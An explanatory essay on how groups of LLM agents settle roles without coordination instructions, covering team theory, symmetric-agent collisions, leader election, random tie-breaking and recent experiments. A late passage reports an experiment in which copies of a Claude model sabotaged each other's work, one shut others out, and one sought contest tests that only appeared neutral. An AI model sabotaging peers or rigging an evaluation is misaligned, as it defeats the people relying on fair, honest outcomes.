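# How groups of AI agents settle on roles without being told how to coordinate

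## What it means for agents to settle roles by themselves

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to do and then do it. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), developers usually give the model a profile (text describing its character or job), a memory, a planning method, and tools such as web search or a way to run code. The text of an agent's instructions is its prompt. Two agents can run on the same language model and still be separate, because each has its own prompt and memory and neither can read the other's reasoning.

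Developers often put several such agents on one task. One agent might write a program while another writes the tests that check it. A role is the part of a joint task that one agent takes on, and in many systems a person assigns the roles beforehand. MetaGPT, one of the systems surveyed in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), makes its agents project manager, architect, developer and so on. But the right division of labour can change during the work, as Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Scene*. Agents that could divide the work themselves would avoid this problem, but each would have to choose a part that fits the parts the others choose, often before it knows what those are.

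### The two-job game

The smallest version of the problem has two agents and two jobs, writing the code and writing the tests. Each agent picks a job without seeing the other's pick. The team needs both jobs done, so it scores 1 if the agents choose different jobs and 0 if they choose the same one.

| | B writes the code | B writes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes the code** | 0 | 1 |
| **A writes the tests** | 1 | 0 |

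A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The two-job game has two pure equilibria, meaning that each agent picks a job without randomising. In one, A writes the code and B writes the tests, and in the other they swap. Both score 1, the highest possible score, and the payoffs favour neither, because swapping the names of the jobs leaves the payoff table unchanged. In a third equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin to choose its job. If B picks each job half the time, A succeeds half the time whatever it does, so A has nothing to gain by changing. The team then scores only 1/2 on average.

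Thinking harder about B does not help A much, because each expectation depends on another. A should write the code only if it expects B to write the tests. B will do that only if it expects A to write the code, so A must also consider what B expects of A, and then what B thinks A expects of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces this regress for a couple looking for each other in a four-storey department store. Real couples tend to find each other anyway. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that Nash equilibria do not explain why people who cannot talk coordinate better than purely rational agents would.

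### Matching and splitting

The two-job game is a splitting problem, in which agents succeed only by choosing different options. In a matching problem, they succeed only by choosing the same option. The philosopher David Lewis gives everyday examples of both in *Convention*. Two people who want to meet must go to the same place, and they hardly care which. Two people whose phone call cuts out must do different things, since they reconnect only if one calls back while the other waits. Lewis's payoff table for the phone call is the same as the two-job table except for the labels. Splitting problems can also involve more than two agents, as when Lewis's campers look for firewood and each need a direction that nobody else has taken.

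The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) accounts for the cost of a phone call by giving the person who waits a payoff of 2 and the person who calls a payoff of 1. Each person would therefore prefer that the other call. The two-job game doesn't have this conflict because both agents share a single score.

An agent can be good at matching problems, where the players need to make the same choice, and very bad at splitting problems, where they need to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single rounds of both without exchanging messages. The agents knew the payoffs and that the other player ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which the players behave alike. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google,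 scored above 0 on matching and below −0.5 on splitting. Identical reasoning helps players agree but leads to collisions when they need to differ. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still did well on both, scoring at least 0.86 on each.

Much ordinary work requires people to act together on some tasks and separately on others. When two people move house, they have to lift the sofa together, but the boxes go faster if each person takes different ones. Yuan and colleagues built a test of this mix, DivvyBench, in which agents clear coloured balls from a table. Some balls come off only when exactly one agent selects them, and others only when every agent selects them in the same step. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot send messages. Making their choices more random led them to select different balls on some steps, as the first kind requires, but made them less successful with the second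 kind. An agent facing both kinds therefore has to work out what each ball requires before it can sensibly decide whether to select the same ball as its partner.

Lewis thought the difference between "same" and "different" actions was spurious. Suppose two people whose phone call was cut off both follow the rule "call back if and only if you made the original call". Under that description they do the same thing, so the splitting problem becomes a problem of matching on a rule. Lewis is right about this, but the rule works only because both people know who made the original call. Two agents with identical prompts and no history may have no such fact to use. So whether a problem calls for splitting depends partly on what the agents can see, and giving them a visible difference can turn a splitting problem into a matching one.

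### How much the agents are told

"Without explicit coordination instructions" can describe prompts that differ a good deal. It helps to separate four levels of instruction, which in the two-job game might look like this:

| Level of instruction | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| The goal only | "This program needs code and it needs tests. You and another agent will each do one of these jobs. Choose one." |
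| A general principle | The same, plus "Before choosing, think about what the other agent is likely to do." |
| A procedure | The same as the first, plus "Agent 1 chooses first. Agent 2 sees that choice and then chooses." |
| An assigned role | "You write the tests. The other agent writes the code." |

A general principle guides how agents think about coordinating and leaves the answer to them. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used one much like the sample, instructing some agents to "think about what other agents might do". Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, wrote a stricter one, under which agents should avoid arbitrary conventions. One of its test questions is "Is there a role assignment that could be flipped?" This was good advice in a game that had a safe option with a guaranteed payoff, and agents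 who read it took that option. The principle doesn't help in the two-job game, because both good solutions can be flipped, which rules them out, and there is no safe option.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) tests a procedure in which agents work in a fixed order, and each one reads the finished work of those before it and then names its own role. It also tests an arrangement in which one agent assigns roles to all the others. This puts the others at the fourth level, even though no human chose their roles.

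An agent can have a title without having an assigned task. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents what they call public roles, such as Leader and Follower, but the title Leader does not specify which balls to pick up. An agent that knows only its title is still at the first level.

Some prompts fall between levels. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that built a fantasy computer game under three prompts. The baseline told them to form teams and work with each other, which already gives them a little more than the goal. A second prompt listed the kinds of team to form, and a third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all of them. This is only weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because Anthropic also found that the models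 had poor taste in games, which no division of labour would fix.

"Unassigned" can cover very different levels of instruction, so the discussion of each experiment below includes its place on this scale. The level of instruction is separate from how agents are able to coordinate. Anthropic's agents could talk in a forum, whereas the agents in Sinishaw and colleagues' games had no communication channel and knew only the rules and the identity of their partner's model.

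### What agents know about each other

An agent with an assigned role may still be unsure what the other agents are doing. Suppose a developer tells agent A to write the code and agent B to write the tests, but doesn't tell either agent about the other's instructions. A cannot be sure that B isn't writing code too. Even if both prompts contain the whole plan, A may not know that B has seen it.

Common knowledge would remove the doubt entirely. A plan is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The encyclopedia's entry on common knowledge illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is running late. Every student might know this while believing that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, and knows that they know that too. The announcement can matter even though it tells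 nobody anything new about the instructor. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a prompt that contains the plan and a statement that every other agent has received the same text, provided the agents believe that statement.

The choice of partner also matters. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself, and cross-play pairs it with an independently produced partner. In machine learning, self-play often means training an agent by having it play against copies of itself, but here it means only the pairing. Hayler and colleagues compute a cross-play score by letting the two agents swap seats and averaging the results.

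An agent can score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. For example, one developer's agent might always write the code in seat 1 and the tests in seat 2 of the two-job game, while a second developer's agent does the opposite. Each scores 1 every time it is paired with a copy of itself. But when the first agent is in seat 1 and the second is in seat 2, both write code, and when they swap seats, both write tests, so their cross-play score is 0. Hayler and colleagues found a milder gap when they asked language models to write complete strategies as code. Strategies that did well in self-play did markedly worse with independently written partners. A good self-play result therefore shows that an agent has some consistent way of dividing the work, but not whether anyone else's agent shares it.

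### Different, good and lasting

A claim that agents "developed roles" may mean any of three things, each of which requires separate evidence: that the agents did different things, that they divided the work well, or that they kept the same division over time.

Agents can fail even to differ from one another, as when 18 of 30 agents in an Anthropic experiment gave their separate branches of a project the same name. But difference alone is not enough. Riedl had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and probably overshoots, so the group does better when some agents change their guesses and others keep theirs. Groups given only the rules of the game showed little useful coordination. Giving each agent an invented personality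 produced stable differences between them, but those differences complemented one another in a way that served the goal only when Riedl also instructed the agents to think about the others.

This second question is easy to miss in the two-job game, because every split there earns the top score. Suppose instead that A is the better programmer, so the team scores 1 when A writes the code and B writes the tests, 0.6 when they do the reverse, and still 0 when they choose the same job. The worse split is still a Nash equilibrium, because the score would drop to 0 if either agent switched alone. Two agents can therefore settle into compatible roles that neither has a reason to leave on its own, even though both would be better off if they swapped.

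Whether agents should keep the same roles depends on the work. Across Dochkina's experiments, eight agents came up with 5,006 different roles, and agents that chose their own roles in a fixed order still did better work than agents under a central coordinator. The count probably overstates how much roles changed, since some may be the same work under different names. Changing roles does little harm when each task is new and every agent can see what has already been done. It does more harm when an agent has built up knowledge of its part, or when the others need to know in advance who will handle what.

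Three older theories address different parts of this problem. Team theory, from economics, covers which division of labour is best when several decision makers share one payoff but have different information. It can show that A should write the code, but not how A and B would arrive at that plan unless someone gave it to them. The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points is meant to explain how people who cannot talk pick the same one of several equally good options, by each choosing the one they expect the others to find obvious. Lewis's theory of convention concerns recurring problems, and explains that an arbitrary solution persists once people have it because nobody has a reason to abandon it while they expect everyone else to keep to it.

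## Team theory: the best division of labour given who knows what

Team theory began as part of a larger study of organisations. Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) starts with teams because they are a particularly simple form of organisation. Team members share a payoff, so none of them gains by lying or holding back.

The economist Roy Radner worked out much of the mathematics. *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) circulated as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation, an economics research centre at Yale, and appeared in a statistics journal in 1962. Marschak and Radner had drafted the second chapter of *Economic Theory of Teams* by 1958 and published the book in 1972.

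Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, described the team's members in a way that suits AI agents better than it suits the factory managers in their model. They imagined an engineer who controls a set of production units through computers. The channels between the computers have limited capacity, so no computer can use all the relevant facts. The engineer programs each computer so that the whole system produces as much as possible on average.

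### States, information and decision rules

A state, s, describes everything that affects the payoff and that the agents don't control, and it occurs with probability p(s). In state s, agent i observes only ηᵢ(s). The functions η₁ to ηₙ together form the information structure, the account of which agent knows what when it acts. Agent i also has a decision rule, δᵢ, which gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. In state s it therefore does δᵢ(ηᵢ(s)). The payoff, u, depends on the state and on what everyone does, and the team's expected payoff is its average over the states:

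U(η, δ) = Σₛ p(s) × u(δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s)), s)

Agent 1's rule can use only η₁(s). If two states look the same to agent 1, it has to act the same way in both, even when different actions would be better for the team. A team optimum is a set of rules that maximizes U for a given information structure.

### Two agents with hidden skills

Suppose that each agent in the two-job game has a skill. A is good either at writing code or at writing tests, with a chance of 1/2 for each. The same goes for B, independently of A, and neither agent can see the other's skill. The team scores 0 if either job goes undone. Otherwise it scores 1, plus 1 for each agent whose job matches its skill. The four possible states are equally likely, and each plan below earns the following in them:

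| A's skill | B's skill | Fixed assignment: A codes, B tests | Both follow their skill | A announces its skill and follows it, B takes the other job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code | code | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| code | tests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| tests | code | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| tests | tests | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

Without messages, each agent has four possible rules that don't involve chance: always code, always test, follow its skill, or go against its skill. None of the sixteen possible pairs of rules averages more than 2. The fixed assignment is therefore a team optimum, and so is the reverse assignment, in which A tests and B codes. Both ignore the agents' skills. An agent gains nothing from knowing its own skill here, because acting on it makes the agent unpredictable to its partner, and a collision loses more than a good match gains.

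A fixed assignment requires the two agents to have different rules. If they must share one rule, the best they can do is follow their skills. To check this, let c be the probability that an agent skilled at code writes code, and t the probability that an agent skilled at tests writes tests. If both agents use the same c and t, and randomise separately, the expected payoff works out as

1/2 + (c + t)/2 − (c − t)²

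The middle term is largest when both probabilities are 1, and the last term is then zero, which gives 1.5. Ignoring skill and tossing a coin (c = t = 1/2) gives only 1. Skills help agents that are otherwise alike because agents with different skills act differently, but half the time their skills match and they collide. To reach 2, the agents would need to differ in some other way.

### Why good teammates can get stuck

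A person-by-person optimum is a set of rules in which no agent can raise the team's average payoff by changing its own rule alone. It is the same as a Nash equilibrium when every agent receives the team's payoff. The rules are a person-by-person optimum if both agents follow their skill. Suppose B does so and A is skilled at code. If A writes the code, the team gets 0 when B also writes code and 3 when B writes the tests. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1.5. If A writes the tests instead, the average is 1. The same reasoning applies when A is skilled at tests, so A has no reason to change its rule, and neither does B.

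Yet the pair could earn 2 if A always coded and B always tested. If A switched to "always code" first, while B kept following its skill, the payoff would fall to 1.25. Two agents that take turns improving their own rules, and reject any change that lowers the payoff, will therefore never make that switch.

Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, but the reverse doesn't hold. *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (Bauso and Pesenti, 2012) studies teams whose members each choose 0 or 1. One example contains a small matching problem in which the team's loss is 0 if two members both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 4 or 6 if they differ. Once both have chosen 1, neither can lower the loss alone, although switching together would reduce it to 0. A team can therefore get stuck with a worse outcome in matching problems, just as it can in splitting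 problems.

Radner found a condition that rules these traps out. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) states his theorem for a class of static teams, in which no agent's information depends on what another agent does. If the cost is continuously differentiable (it changes smoothly with the decisions) and strictly convex, the team has exactly one person-by-person optimum, which is also the team optimum. A strictly convex cost corresponds to a strictly concave payoff, meaning that a plan halfway between two others always earns more than the average of what those two earn.

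A payoff of this kind is like a single rounded hill. If you go downhill whether you walk north, south, east or west, you are at the top. The condition is plausible when two agents decide how many hours to put into a shared report, since a few more or fewer hours change the result only a little.

Choices between whole jobs violate the concavity condition. In the plain two-job game, let x be the probability that A writes the code and y the probability that B does. The expected payoff is x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). It equals 1 when A codes and B tests (x = 1, y = 0) or when they swap (x = 0, y = 1). Halfway between these plans, each agent picks a job by coin toss and the payoff is 1/2. A concave payoff would be at least 1 there. The payoff therefore has two maxima with lower values between them, and the same is true whenever two divisions of labour are both good but a mixture of them leads to collisions.

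Bauso and Pesenti also consider letting several members revise their choices at once. This would work in the skill game, since A and B could move from 1.5 to 2 in one step. But they would have to know that they were revising together and which of them should take the code, which is most of the original problem.

### What a message is worth

The value of a message is the best expected payoff the team can get with it, minus the best it can get without it. In the skill game, the best expected payoff without messages is 2. If A tells B its skill, A can do the job it is good at while B takes the other, and the expected payoff rises to 2.5. The message is therefore worth 0.5, and the team should do without it if sending it lowers the payoff by more than that. A reply from B would add nothing, because A's message already leads to the best possible result in each case. When the skills differ, the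 team gets 3. When they coincide, one agent has to work outside its skill, so the team can get at most 2.

Groves and Radner found something similar in a much larger team, where a resource manager shares out a scarce input among many factories and each factory's manager knows things about its own production that nobody else knows. They compared four information structures, ranging from no communication to everybody learning everything. In one of the intermediate structures, the resource manager announces a price once, and each factory manager replies with the amount they would want at that price. This did exactly as well as having every factory manager report all they knew to the resource manager. It fell short of full communication, but the shortfall became negligible in percentage terms as the number of factories grew. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*,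 similarly concluded that once the resource manager is fully informed, also informing everyone else adds almost nothing to average output in a large team.

These results depend on the form of the problem (Groves and Radner, for instance, assume quadratic production functions), and in both models one member is already the resource manager. In the skill game, nobody has been assigned such a role. A message from B would be as useful as one from A, but the agents still have to settle who sends one and who gives way.

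Suppose both announce their skills at once. If the skills differ, each takes the job it is good at. If both say "code", the announcements don't settle who should test. If both then insist, or both give way, they collide, and the average over all four states is back to 1.5. If each tosses a coin whenever their skills coincide, the average is 2. So two messages without a rule for ties are worse than one message from an agreed speaker.

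Unequal stakes can determine which agent should speak. If B's skill added 2 to the payoff instead of 1, a message from B would bring the average to 3.5 and a message from A only to 3, so B should speak. With equal stakes, choosing the speaker is also a splitting problem, because one agent has to lead and the other has to follow. The theory of cheap talk studies how agents might solve this problem with messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs.

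### Who works out the rules

Groves and Radner's engineer writes every computer's program, so the engineer can pick any team optimum and install it. Of the four levels of instruction, such agents have either a procedure or an assigned role. Agents that know only the goal face the same problem as in the plain two-job game, because the skill game without messages also has two equally good solutions, one for each fixed assignment.

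Team theorists also assume much shared knowledge. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the probabilities and the way each agent's observations arise are common knowledge. If two agents had different guesses about how often skills coincide, each could solve the problem correctly and they could still arrive at incompatible rules.

Even with all this settled, finding the best rules can take too much computation. An agent with m possible observations and k possible actions has kᵐ possible rules. In the skill game, each agent has 2² = 4 rules, so checking all sixteen pairs was easy. With ten possible skills and ten jobs, each agent has 10¹⁰ rules, and two agents have 10²⁰ pairs. Cleverer methods can avoid checking every pair in some problems, but *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every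 large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, cite a 2002 result by Bernstein and colleagues that exact planning can be intractable for decentralised agents even over a finite number of steps.

Problems also become harder when one agent's action changes what another agent sees, as when agents edit the same file. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed such a problem with two agents, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. In a static team with that kind of cost and noise, the optimal rules would be linear. His problem also has an optimal solution, but it isn't linear, and its explicit form was still unknown when Gupta and colleagues wrote about it in 2015.

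For concave team problems, *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) shows how to attach what it calls shadow prices to the limits on each agent's information, which makes the problem easier to solve. The method requires that any mixture of two permitted actions also be permitted, so it does not apply when agents must choose between whole jobs.

For dividing roles, team theory is more useful as a benchmark than as a description of how agents decide. It gives the best score agents could achieve given what they know and which messages they can send. An experimenter can then measure how far a real team falls short of that score.

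### How much language models lose by working as a team

Park and colleagues measured this shortfall in October 2026, using contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem they identified a set of facts that settles the answer only if none is missing. They then compared a single model that had all the facts, a team whose members each had one of the facts, and a team whose members had to find their facts in longer documents. In both teams a coordinator chose who spoke, asked the questions and made the final decision, so the agents were following a set procedure.

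Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, splitting the facts among a team lowered the average success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find the facts in the documents lowered it by a further 19.9. In theory the first loss could be close to zero if messages were long enough for members to report all the facts they had. On two collections of legal documents, raising the limit on GPT-5.5's messages from 32 to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

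One result contradicts the theory more directly. Extra information can't hurt a team that uses optimal rules, because those rules can ignore it. But when Park and colleagues gave some members of teams solving tax problems background documents and none of the needed facts, the teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those members' messages and reran only the final decision, success rose to 68.9%. The necessary information was available both times, so in a team like this, members with nothing useful to contribute can help by staying quiet.

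The best way of taking turns also depended on who knew what. Park and colleagues compared a system in which each speaker picks the next with one in which everyone speaks at once. On the legal problems, picking the next speaker did 3.9 points better when the whole team already shared one of the facts, but 9.8 points worse when the team had an extra member with no facts. This agrees with team theory, in which the value of a message depends on what the agents already know.

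Getting the right member to speak wasn't always enough. In a set of finance problems where one member sometimes held most of the facts, the members with facts nearly always got to speak, but the coordinator's questions were too narrow to bring out everything they knew. Replacing these questions with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra loss caused by concentrating the facts in one member.

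Training can improve the rules without anyone having to calculate them. Park and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a reward that depended only on the quality of the final decision. In one version without a coordinator, each speaker either chose who would speak next or ended the discussion. The training data included no teams of four for one of the two finance collections. On held-out problems from that collection with four-member teams, the share of discussions in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5% after training, and the average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%.

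In another version, the researchers trained a coordinator together with the participants. On problems from the collection used for training, the coordinator went from questioning every member in 80.6% of cases to 100%. On a different collection of contracts, it questioned everyone in all 26 cases, up from 20, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Training with a shared payoff can therefore teach agents to take turns more fully, but that doesn't guarantee better decisions. The results for each version also come from a single training run.

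In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the coordinator and used puzzles that most models can solve alone, such as mazes, family trees and schedules. They split each puzzle so that neither half was enough to solve it, and gave two copies of the same model one half each. The copies could exchange messages, and their instructions explained how this worked but assigned no roles. The collaboration tax is one model's score with the whole puzzle minus the pair's score.

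Across 32 kinds of puzzle and eleven models, pairs scored on average 28% lower than one agent working alone. The loss was largest on mazes and other spatial puzzles, at 44%, and smallest on scheduling and similar constraint puzzles, at 15%. It was also smaller for more capable models. The eleven models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind the current frontier, so the loss is probably smaller for newer models.

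Sun and colleagues tested how much of the loss came from the difficulty of fitting two partial descriptions together, rather than from teamwork, by giving both halves, still separate, to one agent. On the spatial puzzles, a single agent scored 0.748 with the whole puzzle and 0.699 with the two halves, while a pair scored 0.426. Across the three families of puzzle, between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only with a second agent.

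Failed conversations tended to go wrong in four ways. Agents stated things that neither of them had seen, didn't ask for what they were missing, never combined their halves of the information, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map and proposed a route that went through a wall on that map. It ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner couldn't check the route.

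Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt: cite a source for every claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the other agent redo the work before finishing. The pairs had previously been given little more than the goal. Giving them this procedure recovered about 38% of the tax (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). The models themselves hadn't changed, so at least that much of the loss came from how they worked together.

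There were also two exceptions on the constraint puzzles, where two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than one copy with the whole puzzle, and so did two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This couldn't happen under optimal rules, because a single agent with all the information could do whatever the pair does. But real models don't follow optimal rules, and a conversation may sometimes lead them to do work they would have skipped alone.

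### When the shared facts point the wrong way

A decisive fact doesn't help the team if the agent that knows it doesn't realise it is decisive, or gives way to the others. Psychologists test for this with a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option while facts known only to individual members favour the right one. Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, who had to choose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The agents had to discuss the case before voting, but each had to judge for itself whether to press its own evidence or go along with the rest.

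A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right in about 85% of 400 runs, while groups running on the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. The agents could have shared every relevant fact over their channel, but the groups tended to settle on what everybody already believed, as human groups often do in the same test.

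Agents in a hidden-profile task need to do different things during the discussion to agree on the right answer. Each has to report what only it knows, and at least one has to hold out against the early majority. Models that converge too quickly fail at this, even though the final vote requires them to choose the same answer.

### When the agents don't share a payoff

Team theory depends on members sharing a payoff. Members of an organisation often don't, and Groves asked in 1973 how an organisation could get members with their own aims to behave as if they were a team. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* explains why this is difficult. A good plan depends on information that only the members have, and they may not report it honestly once their interests differ.

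In another Anthropic experiment, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each agent had a clearly assigned job, the highest of the four levels of instruction, but the jobs were incompatible. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it.

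Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or never reached a settlement. Clear roles therefore don't prevent conflict if they don't serve a common goal. The agents that reached a truce did so after recognising that their orders conflicted and that the others weren't hostile.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and let the fastest version win. The agent programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. A member of a true team would have no reason to do this, since it would want whichever test picked the best version. The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the software, giving up what their own users had asked them to do.

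## Symmetry: why identical agents collide

In team theory, A and B may follow different rules, which was worth half a point in the skill game. Two copies of one model with the same prompt have only one rule between them. In the plain two-job game they have no skills to tell them apart either, and they will collide if three things are true:

1. Both agents follow the same rule.
2. Both see the same things before they choose.
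3. The rule leaves nothing to chance, so the same observations always lead to the same choice.

Both agents then pick the same job and the team scores 0. Intelligence doesn't help, because an agent's rule includes all of its reasoning. If a cleverer agent finds a subtle reason to write the tests, so does its copy. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two people who give the same message to the same deterministic algorithm. They get the lowest possible payoff if the answers need to differ, and the highest if the answers need to match.

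### Three ways out

Two agents that follow different rules can split the work every time, for example if A always writes the code and B always writes the tests. But either somebody has to arrange this, which amounts to assigning the roles, or the agents have to differ by luck, which is more likely if they are different models. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to name something (a city, say) that a partner would not name, copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for pairs of different models.

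Agents that share a rule can still take different roles if they see different things, like Lewis's two callers. The rule "agent 1 writes the code and agent 2 writes the tests" works perfectly if each agent can see its own number. This may be how GPT-5.6 Luna did so well on splitting problems, since copies that behave alike can't come close to the top score. Sinishaw and colleagues blame the weaker models' collisions partly on the lack of a player index. But they queried the two copies as Players 1 and 2, and a model that could see its number could have used it.

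The remaining possibility is chance. If each agent tosses a coin to choose between two roles, they end up in different roles half the time. How much they can improve on that depends on whether they can see each other's results.

### Networks of identical machines

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. A network of machines often needs a leader, so one machine must declare itself leader and all the others must declare that they aren't. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that machines in a ring can't choose a leader with a deterministic program if they start without distinct identities. *Leader election*, a chapter of James Aspnes's lecture notes, calls this a classic result.

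The proof goes round by round. All the machines start in the same state, so they all send the same messages. They therefore all receive the same messages, do the same calculation and end the round in the same state. This remains true after any number of rounds, so either every machine declares itself leader or none does.

Angluin's result is stronger than the argument about the two-job game, because her machines can exchange messages without limit. Two identical agents might both open with "I'll write the code", both reply "Fine, I'll write the tests instead", and go on like this forever. Kuhn adds in *Theory of Distributed Systems* that the result still holds if the machines are told how many of them there are, or can tell clockwise from anticlockwise.

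The shape of the network matters. Another set of lecture notes, *Leader Election*, contrasts the ring with a star, in which one central machine is connected to all the others. That machine can recognise its position by counting its connections, so it can become the leader without a name.

### Random numbers that everyone can see

In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) work out what agents can achieve by chance. They use the XOR game, which is another name for the two-job game. In the larger version, n players each choose one of n or more actions and score only if all their choices are different.

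Under one definition, two agents are identical, or "homogeneous", if they always produce the same output when given the same input and the same random bits (0s and 1s). Homogeneous agents given the same input can therefore act differently, but only if their random bits differ.

Suppose each of n homogeneous players draws k random bits and announces them to the rest. Patil and colleagues prove that the players' best chance of dividing n jobs equals their chance of agreeing on an order in this way. If all the strings of bits are different, the players can rank them. The player with the lowest string takes the first job, the next takes the second, and so on. The announcements can even be anonymous, since each player knows its own string. But if two players draw the same string, they also receive the same announcements, so they are in the same position throughout and choose the same job. The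 best chance of a clean split is therefore the chance that all the strings differ:

(1 − 1/2ᵏ) × (1 − 2/2ᵏ) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ)

Here k is the total number of random bits each player uses. Two players succeed half the time with one bit each, three quarters of the time with two, and about 99.9% of the time with ten. The theorem also shows that choosing who goes first, which is already a splitting problem in the skill game, is exactly as hard as dividing the jobs.

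Patil and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks trained by trial and error, with all agents sharing one network. In their design, each agent draws a random number that the others can see, and ignores any agent whose number is lower than its own. With this design, the success rate was 1.0 for two agents with two actions and for three agents with three actions.

Six standard methods scored 0 when each agent took the action its network rated highest. When the agents instead sampled actions from the network's probabilities, the methods scored 0.5 with two agents and 0.22 with three. The 0.5 comes entirely from chance, although Patil and colleagues call these methods deterministic. A seventh method also reached 1.0, because its agents act in a fixed order.

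The researchers then replaced the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, and the scores fell back to 0 and 0.5. Dropout makes each agent's behaviour vary, but it gives an agent no information about where it stands relative to the others. Dropout also did worse in a simulated battle with more units than the agents had trained on. Agents with the ranking won 49.7% of the time, and agents with dropout never won. In the battle used for training, though, agents with dropout won every time, while agents with the ranking won only 83.2% of the time.

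The ranking was also hard to learn in larger groups. With five agents in the XOR game, training failed even when the researchers added guidance to the reward, because agents that start by choosing at random almost never succeed.

### How often independent choices differ

Suppose n identical agents each pick one of n jobs at random, without communicating. If one agent favours a job, its copies do too, so they do best by giving every job the same probability. Of the nⁿ equally likely combinations of choices, n! cover every job. The chance that all the jobs are covered is therefore n!/nⁿ, which gives the figures of 0.5 for two agents and 0.22 for three.

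| Agents and jobs | Chance of a clean split | Average share of jobs covered | Average number of rounds to a clean split if everyone redraws each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 70% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 68% | 10.7 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 67% | 26 |

The share of jobs covered falls much more slowly than the chance of covering them all, and never drops below about 63%. Random choice is therefore mediocre when each finished job is worth something by itself, but it almost always fails when a large team needs every job done at once.

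Having more jobs than agents makes collisions rarer. Yuan and colleagues give the general limit in their Proposition 4.1. If N agents choose independently among K targets, all with the same probabilities, their chance of choosing N different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With as many targets as agents, this formula again gives n!/nⁿ. The formula is also the same as Patil and colleagues', with K in place of 2ᵏ. Announcing a random string is like choosing from a list of jobs so long that collisions are rare. The ranking then determines which agent gets each real job.

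The proof is short for two agents. If each picks target k with probability pₖ, they both pick it with probability pₖ², so the probability that they collide is the sum of these squares over all K targets. Because the K probabilities add up to 1, this sum is at least 1/K, and it reaches that minimum when they are all equal. For larger teams, Yuan and colleagues use Maclaurin's inequality to show that equal probabilities are also best.

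Two agents facing eight balls therefore choose different balls with probability at most 7/8. To clear the table in the minimum of four steps, they have to do this with eight balls left, then with six, four and two. The probability is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. Agents can choose the same ball every time, however, if both put all their probability on it. The limits on choosing different balls hold for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as both agents have the same probabilities.

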